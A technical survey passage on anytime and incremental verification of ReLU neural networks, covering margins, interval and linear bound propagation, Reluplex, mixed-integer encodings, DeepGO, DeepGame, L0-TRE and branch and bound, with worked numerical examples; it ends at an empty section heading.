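# Anytime and incremental verification of neural networks under time limits

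## What is being verified, and what one check of a region returns

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves mathematically what software can and cannot do. It aims to prove a statement about every input in a set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The set is usually infinite, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph, or all combinations of speed and heading in some range for two aircraft. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in the set makes the network misbehave, or to find one that does.

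Many runs reach the time limit before producing either a proof or a counterexample. Two kinds of method are meant to get useful results from such runs. The user can stop an anytime procedure at any moment and still have a valid result, which improves with more time. Incremental verification proceeds in steps and keeps earlier results.

### The query and the margin

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that every output for those inputs must have. In the most common example, the network is an image classifier, which takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The input set is defined by a correctly labeled image and a small number ε. It contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, so it is a box with one dimension per pixel. The property is that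 the correct class keeps the highest score. If this holds for every image in the set, the network is locally robust at the original image.

The other standard example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One of the paper's ten properties covers an intruder straight ahead and closing. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10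 radians, so the two headings are almost opposite. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations rules out a bad input between the tested ones.

Papers often express the query in reverse, as a search for a violation of the property. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) define the query by an input set and a set of *bad* outputs, and ask whether any input reaches the bad set. SAT (satisfiable) then means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds.

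The margin m(x) reduces the property to one number, computed from the output, that is positive exactly when the property holds at x. For the image classifier, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. For the ACAS Xu property, it is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest score among the other four advisories. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that this works for any combination of linear inequalities on the output. Conditions joined by "and" become a minimum, conditions joined by "or" become a maximum, and extra layers at the end of the network can compute both. The query then asks whether the minimum of m over the input set is positive. Answering it doesn't require the exact minimum, because a proven lower bound above zero proves the property and a single input in the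 set with m(x) ≤ 0 disproves it.

The activation function makes the minimum hard to find. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the result of the first two steps is zero or more, the neuron is active and outputs it unchanged; otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. If every neuron stayed in one state over the whole input set, the network would be a linear function there, which is easy to minimise over a box. But neurons switch on and off across the set, dividing it into many pieces, and the network is a different linear function on each. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the usual warning that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth and width.

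### Three outcomes of a check

Most verifiers compute an enclosure, which is a set containing every output the network can produce on a region. A region is a part of the input set, possibly all of it. Verifiers find the enclosure by bound propagation, computing layer by layer the limits that the network's values cannot exceed on that region. The enclosure usually also contains many outputs that the network cannot produce there.

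Such a check returns the smallest margin anywhere in the enclosure and, when that margin is negative, a candidate input that supposedly attains it (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*). A positive margin proves the property on the region, since the real outputs all lie inside the enclosure. If the margin is negative, the verifier runs the candidate through the actual network. A real violation refutes the property and ends the whole query. If the candidate doesn't violate the property, the check was a false alarm and is inconclusive. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN calls these three results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

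Proofs therefore come from bounds and refutations come from points. A negative lower bound on its own refutes nothing, however negative it is.

An inconclusive check still gives useful information. Verifiers use its signed result to decide whether to split a region, by input interval or by the state of a neuron, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds on the observation that a linear bound may be positive on part of a region even if it is negative elsewhere. The part where it is positive needs no further work.

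Two words describe how far a user can rely on the answers. A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches the right verdict when given enough time. Soundness alone is cheap, because a program that always answers "inconclusive" has it. One round of bound propagation is sound and not complete. (Usage varies a little: Zhang and colleagues, for example, count it as part of completeness that every reported violation is real.)

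### A worked example with interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation. Each neuron gets a lowest and a highest possible value, and the limits for the next layer follow by combining the worst cases: the low end where a weight is positive, the high end where it is negative. Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons, and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3, for x in [−1, 1].

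This query is simple enough to answer with a sketch. The margin rises from 0.3 at x = −1 to 1.3 at x = 0, then falls back to 0.3 at x = 1. Its minimum is 0.3, so the property holds.

Interval arithmetic gives a loose lower bound on the margin for the same query. On [−1, 1], x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0, and ReLU(x) is at most 1. The lower bound is therefore 0 − 2·1 + 0.3 = −1.7, which is far below the true minimum because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. It combines ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which occurs only at x = −1, with ReLU(x) = 1, which occurs only at x = 1, although no single input produces both.

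The check is inconclusive, so the verifier halves the interval and checks each half. On [−1, 0] the second neuron is inactive, and the lower bound is 0 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. This proves the region safe, so it is called closed. On [0, 1] the first neuron is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the lower bound is 1 − 2 + 0.3 = −0.7 and the region stays open. The verifier keeps halving whichever region is open. At each check it also evaluates the margin at the region's midpoint. The minimum cannot be higher than any value the margin takes, so the smallest midpoint value so far is an upper bound on the minimum.

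| Checks so far | New regions and their lower bounds | Global lower bound | Certified share | Smallest midpoint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1]: −1.7 | −1.7 | 0% | 1.3 |
| 3 | [−1, 0]: 0.3; [0, 1]: −0.7 | −0.7 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | [0, 0.5]: 0.3; [0.5, 1]: −0.2 | −0.2 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 7 | [0.5, 0.75]: 0.3; [0.75, 1]: 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.425 |

The global lower bound is the smallest lower bound of any current region, and the certified share is the fraction of the input set already proved safe, measured here by length. After seven checks the global lower bound is above zero, which completes the proof. The exact minimum is still unknown, but it lies between 0.05 and 0.425.

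Suppose the run stops after three checks. The user then has a proof that the property holds on [−1, 0] with a margin of at least 0.3, which later checks cannot undo. They also know that the margin is nowhere below −0.7, that its minimum is at most 0.8, and that any counterexample must lie in (0, 1]. They do not yet know whether the property holds on the whole interval. The certified share of 50% is the probability that a random input lands in the proven region, provided that inputs are uniformly distributed over the interval (later work gave bounds for other distributions). It is not the probability that the property holds, and it gives no information about the other half.

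Splitting is safe because the two halves together cover the original region, so proving the property on each half proves it on the whole. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) makes this soundness argument and also states the assumption that makes splitting worthwhile, which is that the size of the enclosure shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the region. In the example, on the four regions that end at x = 1, the interval bound lies below the true minimum by exactly the width of the region: 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The last gap is smaller than the margin of 0.3, so the bound is tight enough to verify that region.

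A thinner margin requires more checks. If the constant in the formula were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the property would still hold, but the last region would have to be narrower than 0.03, which takes seven halvings and fifteen checks. That is practical with a single input. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, halving a box along every dimension produces 32 boxes, and with hundreds of pixels the method is impractical. For such inputs, verifiers usually use ReLU splitting instead, which divides a query into the case where a chosen neuron is active and the case where it is inactive.

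If the constant were 0, the property would fail at the two endpoints, where the margin is zero. No interval bound near x = 1 would rise above zero and no midpoint would land on 1, so the run would go on forever. *Optimization and Abstraction* mentions a similar risk for gradient-based search, which may miss a true counterexample even in a tiny region. ReLU splitting does terminate, because a network has finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has fixed the state of every one, the remaining problem is linear and the verifier can solve it exactly. Zhang and colleagues base their completeness proof on this.

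The example is hard only for interval arithmetic. α,β-CROWN carries linear functions of the input through the network and ends with a bound m(x) ≥ a·x + b on the whole box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. On [−1, 1] the first neuron equals x + 1 exactly, and the second lies below the straight line (x + 1)/2 that joins its endpoints. Substituting gives m(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.3 = 0.3, so one check finds the true minimum. In larger networks the straight lines approximate thousands of neurons over several layers, and the errors accumulate. Li and colleagues describe splitting the box as the remedy whenever the linear bound is inconclusive.

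### Two meanings of "incremental"

The literature uses the word "incremental" in two senses, and papers seldom say which one they mean.

Incremental verification can mean verifying a single query region by region, as in the example. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* uses the term this way. Its verifier keeps a certificate for each subproblem and combines them into one certificate for the full input set. Zhang and colleagues also call their method incremental, although it searches the subproblems of one fixed query on one fixed network.

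The other meaning of "incremental" is proof reuse, which carries information from one run into a related one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way. It addresses the problem that developers keep changing deployed networks, by rounding the weights or fine-tuning, and complete verifiers had to start from scratch after every change. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the network the same but changes the query slightly, for instance by letting one more input feature vary, and reuses the splits from the previous run.

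The guarantees also differ. A closed region stays closed as long as the query is the same. If the network's weights change, the old bounds don't apply to the new network. Ugare and colleagues therefore reuse the pattern of splits, which only guides where to split, and recompute the bounds. Elsaleh and colleagues found that some old results remain valid when the network is the same and the new query covers a subset of the old inputs, because any combination of neuron states that was impossible before is still impossible. One of their experiments combines both kinds of incremental verification. When a region times out, their procedure halves it, and each half inherits the impossible combinations found so far.

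Anytime and incremental verification are usually compared with single-shot verification, which runs once from scratch on the whole query and reports only safe, unsafe or timeout. The underlying algorithm may be the same. For example, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor, but the run is still single-shot if the user receives only the verdict. In the worked example, a single-shot run cut off after three checks reports "timeout", and the finished proof for [−1, 0] is lost when the program exits.

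### Why no time limit is long enough

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is.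 The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, which equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the published proof. The first concerns inputs between 0 and 1, which Katz and colleagues try to exclude by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. This requirement excludes none of them. At x = 0.5, for example, the result is 0, and setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause come out as 1, whatever the formula. The second gap is that the proof uses a counterexample as a short certificate without limiting how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the active or inactive state of every neuron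 as the certificate. Given these states, a linear program finds the input, and known results on linear programs imply that a counterexample of manageable size exists whenever any counterexample exists.

They also show that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because a verifier can then try every combination of neuron states. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or up to 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300.

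Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no complete verifier can finish every query in time polynomial in the query's size. A longer time limit will settle more queries, but no polynomial limit will settle them all. Queries about safe networks are harder to settle than queries about unsafe ones. A counterexample is short, and one pass through the network confirms it, whereas a proof of safety has to account for the entire input set. If NP ≠ coNP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, some true properties have no short proof.

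These worst cases don't predict how long a particular query will take. Bunel and colleagues note that difficulty depends on the radius ε as well as the size of the network. On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver of Katz and colleagues had to split on far fewer than all 300 neurons, and it settled the head-on property above for every network they tried. It timed out on a property about strong turns, whose input set included nearly every input that one of the networks could receive.

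## Verdict or nothing, and the first bounds that tighten over time (2017–2018)

The first solvers able to handle networks with hundreds of neurons answered only yes or no, and a run that reached its time limit gave neither answer. In 2018 a group based mainly in Oxford published three tools that compute a lower and an upper bound and keep narrowing the gap between them. Few people would choose these tools today, but it is still unclear for them, as for every later anytime verifier, how useful a proof of convergence is when a run has to stop before the bounds converge.

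### Reluplex: a search over ReLU cases

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It can handle a network's weighted sums but not its ReLUs, which are nonlinear. A general-purpose solver can split on every ReLU, but with n ReLUs it may have to solve a linear problem for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of neuron states.

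Reluplex postpones these choices. It gives each neuron two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Linear equations link the variables of neighbouring layers, and the solver may temporarily break the rule f = max(0, b) while it looks for a solution.

One small network in the paper computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Suppose the input set is [0, 1] and an output of 0.5 or more counts as bad. With every variable at zero, y is below 0.5, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output, f₁, to 0.5. That ReLU's input, b₁, is still 0, which violates the ReLU constraint. Raising b₁ to 0.5 fixes this and moves x to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input, b₂, to −0.5. Every equation, bound and ReLU constraint now holds, so the solver returns SAT without splitting, with x = 0.5 as the counterexample.

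Now suppose that outputs of −0.5 or less are bad. The solver can reach such an output by setting f₂ to 0.5, but then b₂ must also be 0.5 and x must be −0.5, outside the input set. If further repairs don't help, the solver splits on the second neuron. In the inactive case f₂ is 0, so y = f₁, which is never negative. In the active case f₂ = −x, which cannot be positive, so y can't be negative here either. Neither case allows a bad output, so the solver returns UNSAT.

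A run that stops between the two cases gives no verdict and no lower bound on the margin. The current values still break a rule, so they are not a counterexample, and refuting one case doesn't prove the property. The simplex method usually has a second phase that optimises a cost function, but Katz and colleagues leave it out because they only need to know whether a solution exists. Reluplex derives limits on individual variables during the search, but any limit derived after a split holds only for the case being searched.

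A user can still get bounds from a yes-or-no solver by running it repeatedly. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) describes a bisection scheme for Reluplex. If the minimum margin lies between −1 and 1, the first query checks whether it is 0 or less, and the next tests the middle of the remaining half. Each finished query halves the interval, but each query is a full verification problem, and one that times out leaves the interval unchanged.

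### Mixed-integer encodings keep a gap

Another exact approach turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints while requiring some variables to be whole numbers. Take a neuron whose value b before the ReLU lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active, and four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly:

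f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ b − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1 they force f = b, and with a = 0 they force f = 0.

The solver first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, and solves the smaller program for each. At any moment, the smallest minimum among the unfinished cases is a lower bound on the margin, and the best actual input found so far gives an upper bound.

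The tightness of the first lower bound depends on l and u. For the margin ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3 on [−1, 1] from the previous section, limits of −1 and 1 on the second neuron give a lower bound of 0.3, the exact minimum. Limits of −10 and 10 are also valid but give −8.7.

Suppose the solver stops with a lower bound of −0.04 and an upper bound of 0.2 on the minimum margin. The property is still undecided, but the user knows that any violation is small, at most 0.04. A yes-or-no interface would print only "timeout", just as it would if the lower bound were −50. The solver also gives no such bounds if the encoding adds "margin ≤ 0" as a constraint and leaves it nothing to minimise. More time may not narrow the gap quickly, because mixed-integer encodings, as Katz and colleagues note, suffer much the same explosion of cases as the naive treatment of ReLUs.

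### Lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

DeepGO, a tool by Ruan and colleagues, only needs to run the network and know a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. It does not analyze individual neurons. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the margin m, then moving the input by a distance r changes m by at most K·r. Layers with ReLU, sigmoid, max-pooling or softmax all have such a constant, so DeepGO also handles networks that Reluplex cannot.

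With one input, evaluating the margin at a point y gives a bound everywhere else:

m(x) ≥ m(y) − K·|x − y|.

On a graph this is an upside-down V with its peak at y. Between two neighbouring evaluations y and y′, the two sloping lines meet at the height

z = (m(y) + m(y′))/2 − K·(y′ − y)/2.

Several evaluations produce a saw-tooth line below the margin. Its lowest point is a global lower bound, and the smallest margin evaluated so far is again the upper bound. DeepGO next evaluates the margin at this lowest point. If the point has height z and the margin there is v, two new low points replace it, both at height (z + v)/2. Since v cannot be less than the current upper bound, each new point lies at least half the current gap above the old one.

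Here is the same example with K = 2, twice the steepest slope of the margin.

| Evaluations | Newest values | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | m(−1) = 0.3, m(1) = 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | m(0) = 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | m(−0.75) = 0.55 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | m(0.75) = 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.3 |

Five evaluations prove the property. With K = 1, three would be enough, and with K = 10, the first lower bound would be −9.7. The fourth evaluation doesn't raise the lower bound because the saw-tooth was equally low at −0.75 and 0.75. Ruan and colleagues claim that the lower bound rises strictly with every evaluation, but they overlook such ties in their proof. They do establish that the lower bound never falls and that both bounds converge to the true minimum.

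With one input, the number of evaluations can also be bounded. While the gap exceeds a tolerance ε, every new interval is wider than ε/K, so an input range of length L needs at most about K·L/ε evaluations. For more inputs, DeepGO nests the procedure, so each evaluation in the search over the first input is itself a minimisation over the remaining ones. The number of evaluations therefore multiplies with each added input, although the errors only add up. With K = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, one input needs about 20 evaluations and eight inputs may need 20⁸, or about 26 billion. DeepGO tries to stay below this worst case by always continuing with the most promising subproblem. The number of hidden neurons affects only the time per evaluation.

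The first experiment used networks with two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 10. Sherlock, the third tool in the comparison, alternates between a mixed-integer solver and gradient-based local search.

| Layers | Neurons | Reluplex | Sherlock | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 min 55 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 13 min 58 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | timeout | 17.8 s | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | timeout | 7.6 s | 5.3 s |
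| 1 | 1,000 | timeout | 7 min 58 s | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | timeout | 9 min 48 s | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was 36 times faster than Sherlock, but nearly all of that speedup comes from the last two networks. On the other four, DeepGO was about twice as fast in total. They took the times for Reluplex and Sherlock from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful machine, and trained their own networks on that paper's data. The networks also had only two inputs, which makes them easy for a method whose running time grows with the number of inputs.

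The second experiment covered seven digit classifiers with 5 to 19 layers. The images had 14 × 14 pixels, but only eight pixels could vary at a time, each over its full range. The tolerance was 0.05. For one image of a zero, DeepGO found that no change to the eight chosen pixels could lower the network's confidence below 74.36%, so the label was safe. On another image, the confidence of the deepest network could fall to 1.8%. The paper gives these final ranges but no running times.

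All these bounds depend on K being valid. A guaranteed constant for a deep network is often very loose, so DeepGO can estimate K from the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluations, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise convergence, because with enough evaluations the estimate exceeds the true maximum slope. Before that point, the lower bound can be false. For example, the margin −ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3 is 0.3 at both ends of [−1, 1] and −0.7 in the middle. A run that starts from the two ends and relies on this estimate computes a slope of 0 and sets K = 0. Both bounds are then 0.3, so the run stops and wrongly reports the property as proved.

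### Two searches for the nearest counterexample

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) bounds the maximum safe radius instead of a margin. This radius is the distance from a given image to the nearest misclassified one. The paper's tool, DeepGame, searches for it on a grid of images by changing one pixel at a time by a fixed step τ. The paper describes this search as a game in which one player picks a group of pixels and the other changes a pixel in that group. The players cooperate to find the safe radius.

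Monte Carlo tree search finds the upper bound. Starting from the original image, the algorithm follows moves that have led to nearby counterexamples, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches an unexplored position, it adds the possible next moves and continues from each one with random moves until the label changes or the image is too far from the original. It then passes the result back up the tree. The distance to any misclassified image it finds is a valid upper bound, so the algorithm keeps the closest one.

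A second search, A\*, raises the lower bound. For each image it has reached, the search adds the distance from the original to an estimate of the remaining distance to a counterexample, then continues from the image with the smallest total. The estimate is the gap between the top two class scores divided by the sum of two Lipschitz constants, since no shorter change could close that gap. With several rival classes, the tool uses the smallest gap and the largest sum of constants. Once the search has explored every grid image up to some distance without finding a counterexample, that distance becomes the lower bound.

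On one image of a handwritten four, with all 784 pixels free to change, the upper bound after a few iterations was 2.84 in Euclidean distance, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. The network was an ordinary convolutional classifier with 99.36% test accuracy. Each iteration of the tree search took minutes, while each iteration of A\* went from taking minutes to taking hours as the tree expanded. With the work fixed at 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A\*, the gap widened as Wu and colleagues let more groups of pixels vary.

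Finding counterexamples was much easier than proving that none existed. On dashboard photographs with 37,632 input values, changing fewer than five values on average was enough to make a prize-winning traffic-light classifier give the wrong answer. These counts are upper bounds on the smallest change that causes an error, so they don't show that smaller changes are safe.

The search visits only grid images, which further weakens the lower bound but not the upper bound. Wu and colleagues prove that the nearest counterexample on the grid is at most half a cell diagonal farther away than the nearest real one, provided the score gap at every grid point is large enough to rule out a change of class within half a diagonal. For 784 pixels and Euclidean distance, half a diagonal is τ·√784/2, or 14 grid steps. Neighbouring grid points are only one step apart, so they must share a class, and the whole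 region must therefore have one class. This means the condition can hold only where there is no counterexample, and so no distance to estimate. Where it fails, exploring the grid excludes only counterexamples on the grid.

### Counting changed pixels

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, measure distance by the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. For t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their tool, L0-TRE, takes every set of t pixels, tries a few values for each pixel, and records the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. A graphics processor evaluates many combinations at once.

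If the most damaging combination leaves the label unchanged, the lower bound rises to t. For the upper bound, L0-TRE applies the recorded changes one after another, most damaging first, until the label changes. It then removes any unnecessary pixel changes.

The experiments used four values per pixel, so each set of t pixels required 4ᵗ evaluations.

| t | Pixel sets, 14 × 14 image | Pixel sets, 28 × 28 image |
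|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | about 80 million |

Ruan and colleagues computed bounds up to t = 3 for 5,300 small images and up to t = 2 for 2,400 full-size ones, using a different convolutional network for each size. On a small image chosen as a bad case, the upper bound started at 27 pixels, and the gap between the bounds fell from 26 to 1 when t went from 1 to 2. Averaged over the small images, the midpoint between the bounds was 1.97 pixels at t = 1, within 7% of the final value of 2.1. The t = 1 stage took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

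The gap closed quickly because the networks were fragile. Changing about two pixels was enough to fool them, so the search could stop at a small t. L0-TRE takes longer on more robust networks. If a network tolerated nine changed pixels, L0-TRE would have to examine every set of ten pixels, and a 14 × 14 image has about 18 quadrillion of those.

The lower bound isn't a proof, for two reasons. First, the label might change at a pixel value between the four that L0-TRE tries. The paper bounds this error with a Lipschitz constant but leaves it out of the safety theorem. Second, L0-TRE checks the label only at the combination of pixel values where confidence in the correct class is lowest, and with three or more classes the label may change at a different combination. For example, the label is the first class when the confidences are 40%, 30% and 30%, but the second class when they are 45%, 55%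 and 0%, even though confidence in the first class is higher. Ranking the combinations by margin would fix the second problem.

### Convergence and the deadline

All three papers prove that their bounds converge, in DeepGame's case up to the grid error. Convergence means that the gap eventually becomes as small as the user likes, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. A lower bound could stay at zero for any length of time before jumping to the right value, and a gap as wide as the one between 0.012 and 2.84 is also consistent with convergence.

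A theorem is useful for predicting what a method can do by a deadline only if it includes a rate. DeepGO has a useful rate for a single input, about K·L/ε evaluations, provided that K is valid. For many inputs, the rates are too slow to be useful. DeepGame's worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n. The corresponding limit for L0-TRE is (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ evaluations, where ε is here the spacing of the pixel values. For a 14 × 14 image with a spacing of 0.25, that is about 10¹³⁷ evaluations.

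A user who stops a run can see the gap between the bounds and judge whether it is small enough, but can't see whether both bounds are valid. For a safety claim at a deadline, validity matters more than convergence, and convergence doesn't guarantee it. DeepGO with an estimated K converges in theory but can report a false lower bound until the estimate is high enough. One round of interval arithmetic gives a bound that may be loose and never improves, but it is valid as soon as the computation ends.

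According to Wu and colleagues, one weakness of CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, was that it could not improve its bounds over time. Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN solved this by splitting the input set into regions and computing a valid bound for each. These bounds are usually much tighter than one from a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input set. DeepGO always worked next on the place with the lowest bound, and this is still a common way to choose a region.

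Current verifiers still split on ReLU states as Reluplex did, and many still use the linear relaxation behind the mixed-integer encoding. Katz and colleagues also relied on conflict analysis, a technique from satisfiability solving for finding which earlier choices caused a contradiction. The impossible combinations that Elsaleh and colleagues reuse are conflicts of this kind. The grid searches have lasted less well as a proof method, though sampling and local search remain a quick way to find counterexamples.

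## Branch and bound, and what it holds at each moment (2018 onward)

DeepGO and the mixed-integer solvers both use branch and bound, a method optimisation researchers have used since 1960. They divide the problem into parts, compute a lower bound for each part, and keep working on the parts whose bound is still too low. Bunel and colleagues, in a paper first published in 2018, showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are special cases of branch and bound, and many of the leading verifiers now use it. Such a verifier can have a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin at every moment of the search. Both bounds are valid however early the run stops, but users rarely see them.

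### The loop and its two bounds

The verifier keeps a list of open regions, which at the start contains only the whole input set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an open region. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the lowest bound so far; later verifiers use other rules.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in that region, and evaluate the margin at one or more points there.
3. If the lower bound is positive, close the region.
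4. If a point has a margin of zero or less, report it as a counterexample and stop.
5. Otherwise, split the region into parts that together cover it, and add them to the list. Each part starts with the lower bound of its parent.

When no open region is left, the property is proved.

Let L(t) be the global lower bound after t checks, counting both open and closed regions, and let U(t) be the smallest margin evaluated so far. Then at every t

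L(t) ≤ min m ≤ U(t).

The right-hand side holds because U is the margin of an actual input. The left-hand side holds because the regions always cover the whole input set, so the input with the smallest margin lies in one of them. Its margin is at least that region's lower bound, which is at least L.

U never rises, because it is the minimum of a growing set of values. L never falls, provided that parts inherit their parent's bound. Suppose the verifier splits a region R with bound b into R₁ and R₂, and computes new bounds c₁ and c₂ for them. Both parts lie inside R, so b is still valid for each, and the verifier can record max(b, c₁) for R₁ and max(b, c₂) for R₂. Neither value is below b, so the split cannot lower L, the minimum over the list. Without inheritance, L can fall, because a newly computed bound is sometimes lower than the parent's.

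L depends only on the worst region, so it is a poor measure of overall progress. A run can close regions covering nearly the whole input set without changing L.

A verifier that only has to deliver a verdict can save some of this work. Bunel and colleagues point out that, instead of computing a lower bound, it can check whether the relaxed problem has any solution with a margin of zero or less. If it has none, the region is closed. Reluplex works this way, so a stopped run of it has no L.

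### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

The lower bound in step 2 usually comes from a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Suppose a neuron's value z before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Then, for any slope α between 0 and 1,

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on that range, and the lower line passes through the origin. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron can't change state in the region, so its output is exactly z or exactly 0, respectively, and the relaxation adds no error. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same scheme for nonlinear layers in general.

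The verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with its lower line if its weight in the formula is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the inputs. The verifier can minimize that function over a box in one pass by setting each input to the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative.

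In the opening example, the upper line is ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. With it, a single check proves the whole interval with a bound of 0.3, whereas interval arithmetic needed seven checks. This sloping line was part of Planet, a solver that Ruediger Ehlers published in 2017. Reluplex used the flat limit ReLU(z) ≤ u instead. On the same example, that limit gives m(x) ≥ (x + 1) − 2 + 0.3 = x − 0.7, whose minimum is −1.7, no better than interval arithmetic.

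The lower slope α can be chosen freely, but a poor choice loosens the bound. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 is never below 0 on [−1, 1]. The relaxation gives it a lower bound of (α − 1/2)·x, which has a minimum of −|α − 1/2|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.5, while a slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 0. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune all the slopes of a network together by following the gradient of the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so this tuning can also stop at any step.

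Tuned slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program, even though the linear program uses both lower lines (slopes 0 and 1) at once and finds the best bound they allow. The linear program has to treat l and u as fixed for every neuron. Tuning the slopes also tightens these limits in deep layers, because they come from relaxing the earlier layers and so depend on the slopes there. Xu and colleagues report that tuning is also 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

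A fixed rule for the slope takes even less computation, but the bound can get worse after a split, so subregions need to inherit their parent's bound. A common rule uses slope 1 if u is greater than −l and slope 0 otherwise. For ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 2], this gives slope 1 and a lower bound of 0. On the left half, [−1, 0.5], it gives slope 0, and the bound drops to −0.5 even though the region is smaller. A verifier avoids this loss by keeping the parent's bound of 0.

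### Splitting inputs or neurons

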